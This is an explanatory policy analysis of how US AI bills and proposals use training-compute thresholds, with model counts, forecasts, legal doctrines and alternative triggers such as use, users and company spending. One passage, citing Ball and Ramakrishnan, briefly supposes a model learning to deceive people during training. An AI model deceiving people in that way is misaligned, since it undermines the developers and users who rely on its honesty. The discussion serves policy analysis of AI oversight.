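ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by up to life in prison. It would also require ministers to list compute as a "precursor resource". Ministers could then designate suppliers, prioritising those with a large share of the national supply. Designated suppliers would have to record who received computing power and how much. The 2025 proposal would instead have identified data centres by their speed.

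In the United States, ControlAI now campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence. ControlAI and Mark Beall, one of the Gladstone plan's three authors, both supported a bipartisan July 2026 House bill for an AI "kill switch", according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

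## Who could change the numbers, and how fast would they have gone out of date?

Under both Senate bills, only Congress could have changed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Center for AI Policy would have given that power to a new agency, which could have acted faster but would have been easier to challenge in court. Speed matters because a fixed threshold goes out of date. Developers train larger models every year, so more models cross it, and better training methods let developers build equally capable models below it.

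### The two Senate bills

S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, has the most rigid clause for changing its definition of a covered system. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition by issuing a rule, but the rule takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, and S. 2938 creates no faster procedure for it.

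This route could easily take longer than an ordinary amendment, which Congress can pass at any time. Officials would probably have to draft the rule, collect public comments and publish a final version before Congress took it up. But members would then vote on a text that specialists had already worked through. The clause also lets the Secretary propose any definition, including one that doesn't mention compute.

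S. 5616, the Romney group's bill in the U.S. Senate, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes, "if any", at least every two years, though Congress would not have had to adopt them. The bill started from a compute figure, but the Secretary would have had to base the recommendations on models' ability to pose the five risks that the bill covered. If Congress had enacted the bill on the day the senators introduced it, the first recommendations would have been due by December 19, 2026.

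The review covered only the definition of a model. The bill's figure for very large data centres, 10^20 operations per second, had no review clause. But the bill defined advanced chips by their export-control categories, which the Department of Commerce revises by regulation, so officials could probably have kept the chip rules current without asking Congress.

California's later frontier AI law has an arrangement much like S. 5616's. A state department reassesses the definitions every year and recommends updates, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

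The Romney group's April 2024 framework had been vaguer. The text archived by AGORA calls for the figure to be re-evaluated regularly as technology advances, but doesn't specify who would do this, how often, or who would have the final word. The announcement from the Office of Senator Jack Reed calls for something similar for the safeguards. Either an agency rule or a recommendation to Congress would have met these terms, and in December the senators chose the recommendation.

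### Thresholds an agency could change

The numbers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 text, including 10^24 operations, were starting points. By September 1 each year, the new agency's head would have had to review the thresholds for high-concern systems and correct any that were inadequate.

Mowshowitz pointed out in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* that this review required the official to ask whether a threshold was strict enough, but not whether it was still necessary. He wanted the bill to require both, so that the agency would also drop a threshold that no longer made sense.

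He skipped the sections on rulemaking at first and relied on a summary by Google's Gemini model. According to that summary, the agency could update technical definitions and speed up certain rules, while Congress could review and disapprove them. If that is right, a new threshold would have stood unless Congress objected, whereas S. 2938 requires Congress to approve it.

In contrast to the Center's review, the July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider an increase at least every two years and publish the decision with reasons. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule came out.

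The text also directs the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. This is odd, because more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, and the official could only raise it or leave it unchanged. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the aim is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but doesn't explain why the number can only go up. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

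### Two years between reviews

Epoch AI estimates that training compute doubles every six months, which implies a sixteenfold rise over the two years between S. 5616's reviews. The most capable models of late 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A developer that started at 5 × 10^25 and kept up with the trend would reach 8 × 10^26 two years later. One that started at 6.25 × 10^24 would just reach the threshold of 10^26.

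A threshold chosen to cover a few leading models would soon cover many more. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado describes the result as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. She adds that regulators would lose focus as the number of covered models grew.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. About two months after the company in the earlier example trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a rival could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26. After two years, the rival would need only 1.3 × 10^25. By Clark's method, its training run would then cost about $9 million instead of $83 million, and the rival would have no duties under S. 5616.

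The fall to a third is only an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with other rates.

| Compute needed, compared with a year earlier | When a rival could first stay below 10^26 | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | About 3 months | 3 × 10^25 |
| A third | About 2 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| A tenth | About 1 month | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the rival would be exempt long before the first review. A rival would need longer to match a model far above the threshold while staying below it. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained with 10^27 operations would take about two years.

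To correct for the two kinds of ageing, a reviewer would have to change the threshold in opposite directions. Keeping it in the same proportion to the largest training runs would mean raising it sixteenfold in two years, to 1.6 × 10^27 operations. Continuing to cover every model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations at the start would mean lowering it to about 1.1 × 10^25, again assuming that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. The first figure is 144 times the second.

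Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. It should rise with the frontier if the law is meant to give officials an early look at models whose abilities nobody understands yet. It should fall if the law is meant to catch any model that can help someone build a weapon, since that ability is no less dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. S. 5616 directed the Secretary to consider what models could do, which points towards a lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows only a higher one, although its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons.

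A definition can be written to update itself. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second part would have covered models that reached that performance with less compute. After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this performance test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the bill.

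Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would address both ways the numbers can go out of date, but developers would generally have to finish training a model before they knew whether the law covered it.

### The argument over the Center's 2025 text

In 2025, when Green-Lowe was writing publicly about the Center's work, a critic told him that its model law was too prescriptive to survive changes in technology. The critic objected to putting 10^26 in the definition of a frontier system, arguing that nobody knew whether dangerous abilities began there, so there was no reason to keep models above that number under scrutiny forever. The critic expected the law to at first cover many models it wasn't meant for, and later, after advances in algorithms,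 possibly none. The critic wanted Congress to write a broad definition and leave the technical details to the executive branch.

Green-Lowe replied that the text already did this. Its section on rulemaking would have let the agency's head change any of the law's technical thresholds by regulation, so that they continued to protect against major security risks. The clause gave better algorithms as one example of a reason to change them. It also covered the thresholds for chips, hardware clusters and developers. A deputy administrator would have had the main task of keeping the rules up to date.

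Green-Lowe was right about the number, but the critic's broader complaint was that the methods of regulation might need to change too. The rulemaking clause Green-Lowe cited wouldn't have let the agency replace audits and permits with something else. Another participant answered that no bill can foresee everything, and that Congress could pass a new law if different methods were needed. That seems fair, although it means relying on Congress to act, which the clause was supposed to avoid.

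### How fast is an agency?

Changing a number by regulation is faster than passing a law but still slow. An agency normally has to publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule, which can't take effect for another 30 to 60 days. The Institute for Law & AI says it takes several months to several years to reach the final rule. For rules with large economic effects, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

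If the whole process took a year, training compute would grow fourfold between the proposal and the new threshold, at the rate Epoch AI estimated. An agency that wanted the number to be right on the day it took effect would have to set it well above the compute used to train frontier models at the time of the proposal.

Congress can shorten the rulemaking process by setting a deadline or by exempting certain kinds of rules from public comment. Agencies can also skip steps when they have good cause. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China.

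Export controls, the bureau's field, show that the power to change a number can be insufficient. In the 1990s, American controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and officials needed a different way of measuring computers. The institute called the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

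The institute, also known as LawAI, made a similar point about AI in comments to a California policy group. It listed several developments that could make training compute thresholds obsolete, including better algorithms, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one), and the growing amount of computing that models use after training to answer each question.

### What a court might do

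An agency's definition is easier to challenge in court than one in a statute. The institute's analysis, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, considers three legal doctrines.

The first concerns unclear laws. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the judges. The institute's example is a federal law that regulated "small electric motors". In 2010 the Energy Department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today, the judges would decide which definition fitted the law better, unless they found that Congress had left the choice to the department.

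The word "sophisticated" in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework could have caused the same kind of dispute. If Congress had enacted that word without telling an agency to define it, any compute threshold the agency chose would have been open to challenge. The Center's 2025 text avoids this by expressly giving the agency power over the thresholds. *Loper Bright* doesn't stop an agency from defining a term when Congress has told it to.

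The major questions doctrine is a greater danger to a flexible law. Under it, courts won't read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly said so. The institute imagines a licensing law that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security define frontier models and update the definition as needed. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a test of capabilities to cover a new kind of AI that reaches the frontier with very little compute. A court sceptical of regulation might decide that Congress had never clearly authorised this larger and less objective licensing scheme.

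The Center's two texts differ in how clearly they would let an agency switch from compute to capabilities. The 2025 clause refers to technical thresholds, so it clearly covers a change from 10^26 to another number, but a switch to capabilities would be easier to challenge. The 2024 text defined each of its first three tiers mainly by capabilities and used compute only as an initial test, so an agency that later dropped the compute test would still have been applying a standard Congress had written.

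The nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency, is the least immediate threat. A law satisfies it by giving the agency an "intelligible principle", and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935. The institute noted that the Court might tighten the test, but the Court declined to do so in June 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

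None of these doctrines would have threatened a new threshold under S. 2938 or S. 5616, since Congress would have enacted it. To get some of that protection without waiting for Congress every time, the institute suggests putting a general definition in the statute and expressly authorising an agency to fill in and update the details. The authorisation has to cover changes to the measure as well as the number, but a broader authorisation gives unelected officials more power to decide which models the law covers.

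## Which models would the tiers have covered, and does compute pick out the right ones?

No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when the Romney group introduced S. 5616 in December 2024, and only two or three had when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 nine months later. Thresholds of 10^24 or 10^25 would have covered dozens of models. Researchers disagree about whether any compute threshold picks out the dangerous ones. Defenders of thresholds want to use them only as a first filter, followed by closer tests. Critics point out that small models keep catching up with large ones, and that models below the threshold would never get those tests.

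### How many models were above each threshold

The best public counts come from Epoch AI. According to its *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 became the first known model above 10^25 operations in March 2023, and developers announced about two more a month during 2024. Epoch AI had listed 33 such models by mid-2025. The totals below sort that list by release date and add Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

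| Date | Proposal | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Hawley and Blumenthal's framework | 1 | 0 |
| April 2024 | The Romney group's framework; the Center for AI Policy's first text | About 10 | 0 |
| December 2024 | S. 5616 | About 21 | 0 |
| September 2025 | S. 2938 | More than 30 | 2 or 3 |

Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were above 10^25, so the mid-2025 total may have been as high as 55. Epoch's list also includes one model that was still in training, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

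Counts of models above 10^24 are rougher. In early 2024 they would have included GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM and the open model Falcon 180B, as well as the ten or so models above 10^25. By May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 and 33 above 10^25. If the count fell by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, about 100 models were above 10^24 by then. The Center for AI Policy's first text would have required developers to register new models of that size.

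The models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, and possibly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch estimated the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 6.4 × 10^25. If that is right, S. 2938 would have covered xAI's flagship models and missed one of OpenAI's largest.

All these totals count a model and its fine-tuned versions as one model. Both Senate bills would also have applied to firms that alter someone else's covered model, so the number of models subject to legal duties could have been much larger than the number of big training runs.

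### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, Epoch multiplies them as in the formula for Llama 3.1 405B. When Epoch knows the chips and the length of the run, it estimates compute from those. Sometimes it has only the training cost, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's comments suggest that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch converts that figure into a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

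For models with no such information, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fits a curve for each benchmark that relates compute to score, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch hid the compute of known models and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24.

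This method assumes that performance follows compute, which critics of compute thresholds dispute. Epoch doesn't use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that relationship may be different for them.

Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it might be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" if by a factor of 10, and "speculative" if by a factor of 30. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the Senate threshold. A regulator could ask for the developer's own records, so the uncertainty mainly affects forecasters and outsiders checking whether a developer has reported honestly.

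### Forecasts to 2028

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold. They projected the total compute developers would use for training each year and the size of the largest run, then divided the total among large and small models in proportions taken from earlier years. With 90 percent confidence, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 77 and 24.

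Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method and reached a similar number. It projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch concluded that a regulator would have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

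The office that S. 5616 would have created might have been able to manage the workload. On Epoch's median projection, about 57 models a year would cross 10^26 between 2027 and 2030. If officials reviewed every model and took the full 90 days for each, they would have about 14 reviews open at once.

So far, nobody outside the companies can say whether the forecasts were right. At 2024's pace of two models a month, the 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 would have grown to about 69 by the end of 2026, a little short of Kumar and Manning's median. There is less public evidence for 10^26. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year, which would have taken it from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025 to about 5 × 10^27 in September 2026. That month, Epoch still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. Informal estimates put the biggest models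 of 2026 somewhat above 10^27, but their developers haven't published figures. Growth has probably been slower than the forecast assumed, and companies have certainly become more secretive.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that covers every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Under that rule, the number of newly covered models stays almost level, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it. Under a fixed threshold, the number grows every year.

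But a moving threshold depends on knowing the size of the largest run. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations. If a rival had secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the correct threshold would be four times higher, and smaller developers would be filing reports that the law didn't require. A statute using this method would need an official to collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting threshold.

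### Two models under nine proposals

Whether the tiers would have covered Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, depended heavily on where each compute threshold was set. The table treats both as new general-purpose models that their developers want to offer in the United States.

| Proposal | 3.8 × 10^25 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | None | Reports on training, protection of the weights and red-team results |
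| Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, 2023 | Registration and a licence, if comparable to GPT-4 | Registration and a licence |
| Gladstone AI's example, 2024 | Training is illegal | Training is illegal |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Registration and monthly tests, then very likely four permits | Registration and monthly tests, then very likely four permits |
| The Romney group's framework, April 2024 | None | Notice before training, safeguards, an evaluation and a licence |
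| S. 5616, December 2024 | None | Safety and security standards, the developer's own evaluation and notice to Commerce, which may prohibit release |
| ControlAI, March 2025 | Licences for the training run and the data centre | Licences for the training run and the data centre |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2025 | Probably none | A private audit and a deployment permit, if the developer spends $1 billion or more on training |
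| S. 2938, September 2025 | None | Testing by the Department of Energy, and material on request |

The smaller model's developer has no duties under five of the nine proposals. Under the other four, the developer needs the government's permission or can't train the model at all. No proposal imposes only a light duty, although the Center for AI Policy's first text would have started with one.

Grok 4, the larger model, would have faced some rule under every proposal, but not every ban would have covered it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, lists a plan by Miotti whose other figures match ControlAI's. The plan requires oversight above 10^25 and prohibits training above 10^27, twice what Grok 4 used.

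Grok 4 took about 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B and is clearly more capable. It is also a year newer, so compute doesn't explain the whole difference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite having had the most pre-training. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, but if it was below 10^26 operations, S. 2938 would have required testing for Grok 4 and not for a similarly capable model.

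Training compute also doesn't indicate whether a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone can download Llama's weights, while xAI keeps Grok 4's private. That difference could affect the risk of misuse more than a 13-fold difference in training compute.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for how much harm it might cause, since some large models will be harmless and some small ones dangerous. They still favour it as a first filter because, they argue, it is easy to measure early and a compute threshold is fairly hard to evade, as a developer who uses less compute to stay under it generally ends up with a weaker model.

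*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and his co-authors, treats compute as an initial filter. It proposes using a threshold to help regulators identify risky models in advance and to make companies put enough resources into understanding the risks. A law could also impose precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators could lift them when they proved unnecessary.

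S. 2938 and S. 5616 mostly fit this description, because crossing the threshold leads to a test. The Center for AI Policy's first text also mostly fits, because crossing its threshold leads to registration and then to tests. Gladstone's top tier does not fit, because exceeding the threshold is enough to make the training run illegal, so the developer has no model to test.

### Sara Hooker's objection

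Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, better training methods and techniques applied after training all improve a model without adding much to its total compute. She also argued that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so lawmakers have no basis for choosing one number over another. If they must set a threshold, she wanted it to be updated as the field changes and to be one part of a broader measure of risk.

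One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters released in April 2024, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters released in September 2023. The difference in size exaggerates the difference in compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text. Training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. Falcon was therefore 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute, which is still a large difference for models released seven months apart.

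Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker identifies some relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what thresholds can and should do, and misdescribes the laws that contain them. They have a point about what thresholds are for, because much of her criticism applies to a rule that treats every model above the threshold as dangerous and every model below it as safe. If the threshold is only used to select models for closer review, the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly included has to do some paperwork and testing.

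However, a threshold used as a filter can still miss models that need closer testing, and those models then never get it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, came close to the leading American models of December 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the Senate threshold. As more such models appear, the threshold works less well as the filter Heim and Koessler intended. They anticipated this and suggested lowering thresholds or adding other measures if compute became a worse guide to risk.

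Defenders of compute tiers can reasonably answer that a new ability tends to appear first in one of the largest models, so officials who test that model learn what smaller ones may be able to do in a year or two. The warning is useful only if officials can act on it. Neither Senate bill would have given them any power over the smaller models, though under S. 2938 they could have described the problem in their yearly plan for Congress.

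If, as Hooker argues, nobody can predict what a much larger model will be able to do, that is a reason to distrust any particular compute threshold, but also to examine the model before release.

### Compute spent after pre-training

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning added little when they wrote. It usually added about 1 percent, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to recalculate the total each time someone fine-tuned a model.

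The same paper reports that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a developer pre-trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and got the full 20-fold benefit, the model would perform like one trained with 4 × 10^26, well above the Senate threshold. But if the improvements added only 1 percent to the compute, the model's official total would be 2.02 × 10^25, even with every operation counted.

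Some of those improvements have since come to require a lot of compute, because developers train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The model attempts huge numbers of problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the developer rewards the approaches that lead to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Less than a year later, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 this way "at pretraining scale". If that means xAI split the compute evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning, Grok 4 used 2.5 × 10^26 operations on each, and either amount alone exceeds the Senate threshold. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would cross it only if the law counts both.

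Some proposals for international agreements already treat post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* includes one, by Scher and colleagues, that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23.

A compute total for one model also leaves out most of the computing behind it. Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs account for a small fraction of developers' spending on research and development compute. The rest includes experiments and abandoned attempts, and companies use some of it to find better training methods, which let the next model get more ability from the same number of operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if the rules exclude discarded branches of a training run, developers can game them by omitting substantial parts of the work.

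### Compute spent when people use the model

A reasoning model can also do better on a hard question if it gets more time for inference, the computing it does after training to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes, including the EU's AI Act and Biden's order, and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

The paper also lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, to build a model with frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use an unusually large amount of compute for inference. Pistillo has thus helped catalogue ways around compute thresholds, though he defends their use.

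Extra inference at least costs money every time someone uses it. A terrorist group with a small budget gains less from it than from a model that can answer immediately, though a wealthy state could easily afford it. Extra inference also complicates the tests that a threshold triggers. If evaluators give a model one minute per problem and a customer can pay for an hour, a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe. The officials who would have designed S. 5616's evaluation could have specified how much computing the tested model must be allowed, but only for models above the threshold.

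### What counts as "trained using"?

The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 covers a system that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations of computing power. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so it is training in the ordinary sense and should count. Much of the computing time goes to generating trial answers, and a developer might argue that this is only running the model. But the bill defines computing power broadly, including resources used to "run" AI, so the computing used to generate trial answers that feed into training probably counts too.

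Computation used to answer customers does not count toward the threshold, because the past tense of "was trained" excludes it. If it did count, almost any popular model would eventually cross the threshold, and its developer would take on new duties because the product had sold well. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that handled a trillion tokens a day would use 2 × 10^23 operations daily and reach 10^26 in 500 days.

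S. 5616, the other U.S. Senate bill, covers a model "trained with a total quantity of compute power" above the threshold, but doesn't define compute power. The word "total" and the bill's definition of a developer, which mentions both pre-training and fine-tuning, suggest that every stage of training counts. This wording would also make it harder to avoid the threshold by expanding an old model into a new one, since a court could add the compute used to train the old model to the compute used in later training.

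By the same logic, a second company can push a model over the threshold. Suppose one developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The second company would have duties under either bill, although it paid for less than a fifth of the computing, and the first would have none.

Distilling a large model into a small one is harder to bring within either Senate bill. If the large model has 100 billion parameters and writes a trillion tokens of training material, generating that material takes 2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2 percent of the threshold. Counting those operations makes almost no difference, so coverage depends on whether the law also counts the operations that trained the large model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count the training of these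 "teacher" models, as would the European Commission's draft guidelines of 2025. Neither Senate bill mentions teacher models, and a court would probably treat the teacher as a separate model with its own total.

Under S. 5616, distillation could have left both the teacher and the released model untested. A company could have trained a teacher with 10^27 operations and kept it in-house, where the bill wouldn't have covered it because users couldn't access it. The company could then have distilled the teacher into a model of 5 × 10^25 operations and released that one without notifying anyone.

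## What triggers did other federal proposals use instead of compute, or beside it?

Some federal proposals based their duties on what people use an AI system for, how many people use it, or how much money its developer earns and spends. A 2023 Senate bill covered systems that decide who gets a job or a loan, whatever their size. A House bill from the same year covered foundation models with more than 30,000 monthly users. In 2025, two policy scholars argued for covering companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier AI. A House bill of July 2026 combined that idea with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold would determine which developers had duties, and the developers' finances would determine how heavy those duties were.

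### Use

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), or S. 3312, bases its tiers on a system's purpose. Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced it on November 15, 2023. As introduced, the bill defined a "high-impact" system as one built to make decisions that significantly affect a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A "critical-impact" system made similarly significant decisions about criminal justice, the running of critical infrastructure, or the collection of people's biometric data without their consent. Both definitions also required a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

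High-impact systems would have needed transparency reports. Critical-impact systems would have needed a risk assessment and a certification that they met federal standards.

S. 3312 and the compute bills cover mostly different systems. S. 3312 would cover a credit-scoring program that a bank trained on a laptop. A general chatbot trained with 10^27 operations would fall outside its high-impact tier, because nobody built the chatbot specifically to decide on loans or jobs. The bill's listed uses also don't include helping a customer design a pathogen.

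*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law based on use also acts too late for some dangers. Ball, a policy researcher, joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. If a model learns to deceive people, it does so during training, and the businesses that later use it have little chance of noticing. Lawmakers would also have to foresee the dangerous uses of a technology whose uses are still being invented.

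Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such laws can be more burdensome than rules for developers. They cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this employer as a small business, but they also say the bill exempted small businesses, so the burden would have fallen on larger firms.

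### Number of users

Democratic Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. It covered anyone providing a foundation model with more than 30,000 users or 100,000 outputs a month, including outputs from other companies' products built on the model. The Federal Trade Commission would have set standards for what these providers had to publish about their models and training data.

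The bill set no compute threshold and listed compute only among the facts that a provider might have to disclose. Its definition of a foundation model included only a loose size criterion, that such models generally have at least a billion parameters. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of the threshold in the Senate bills.

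The limit on outputs was also so low that a thousand people who each asked four questions a day would have exceeded it within a month. A low limit is tolerable when the duty is to publish information, though a start-up would still have had to prepare the same disclosures as Google.

Ball's own draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), sets a much higher figure. It would require developers to publish a "model behavior specification" if they average at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors might foreseeably use their products. The specification would explain how the system should behave, which rules it may never break and whose instructions come first when they conflict. An annex would cover the protection of minors. Developers of language models designed mainly for children would have to publish the same document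 regardless of how many users they have.

User numbers suit this purpose because the harm a chatbot does to teenagers grows with the number of teenagers who talk to it. They don't measure weapons risks well, since one user may be enough to cause the harm. A model also has no outside users until its developer releases it, so this trigger can't prompt a check before release or cover a model that stays inside the company.

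### The company itself

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover developers rather than models or uses. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration. They also take no position on how strict the duties should be, and say these could range from publishing information to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

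Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that lawmakers will find compute harder and harder to define. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the lost work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, the computing that serves its customers might count as training. They also imagine a covered model that produces a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers could cover the second model because of where its design came from, but they would then need a rule for a third model designed by the second. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions have answers, but they object that a compute threshold needs all the answers in advance, while companies have good reason to prefer the ones that exempt them.

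They see a different problem with capability thresholds, which Sam Altman preferred in 2023. If finding a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, developers have a reason not to look for one, and the public currently relies on them to look.

A law that covers the company can also address risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm rather than a model's weights, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company that constantly updates a widely used AI system is more like a bank than a drug maker. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A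 bank's own conduct can make its products risky overnight, so much of banking law has regulators supervise the bank itself.

A spending threshold also has practical advantages. The paper counts only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and lawmakers without technical training can understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods. A spending threshold should therefore need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, and a high one exempts start-ups.

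Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and with so few companies to watch, such splitting would be easy to spot. Ball's draft counts affiliates together, and control of 25 percent of the votes is enough to make a firm an affiliate.

The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest protecting critical infrastructure against such models, and think strict controls on possessing them could become necessary but would threaten personal liberty. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special oversight, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

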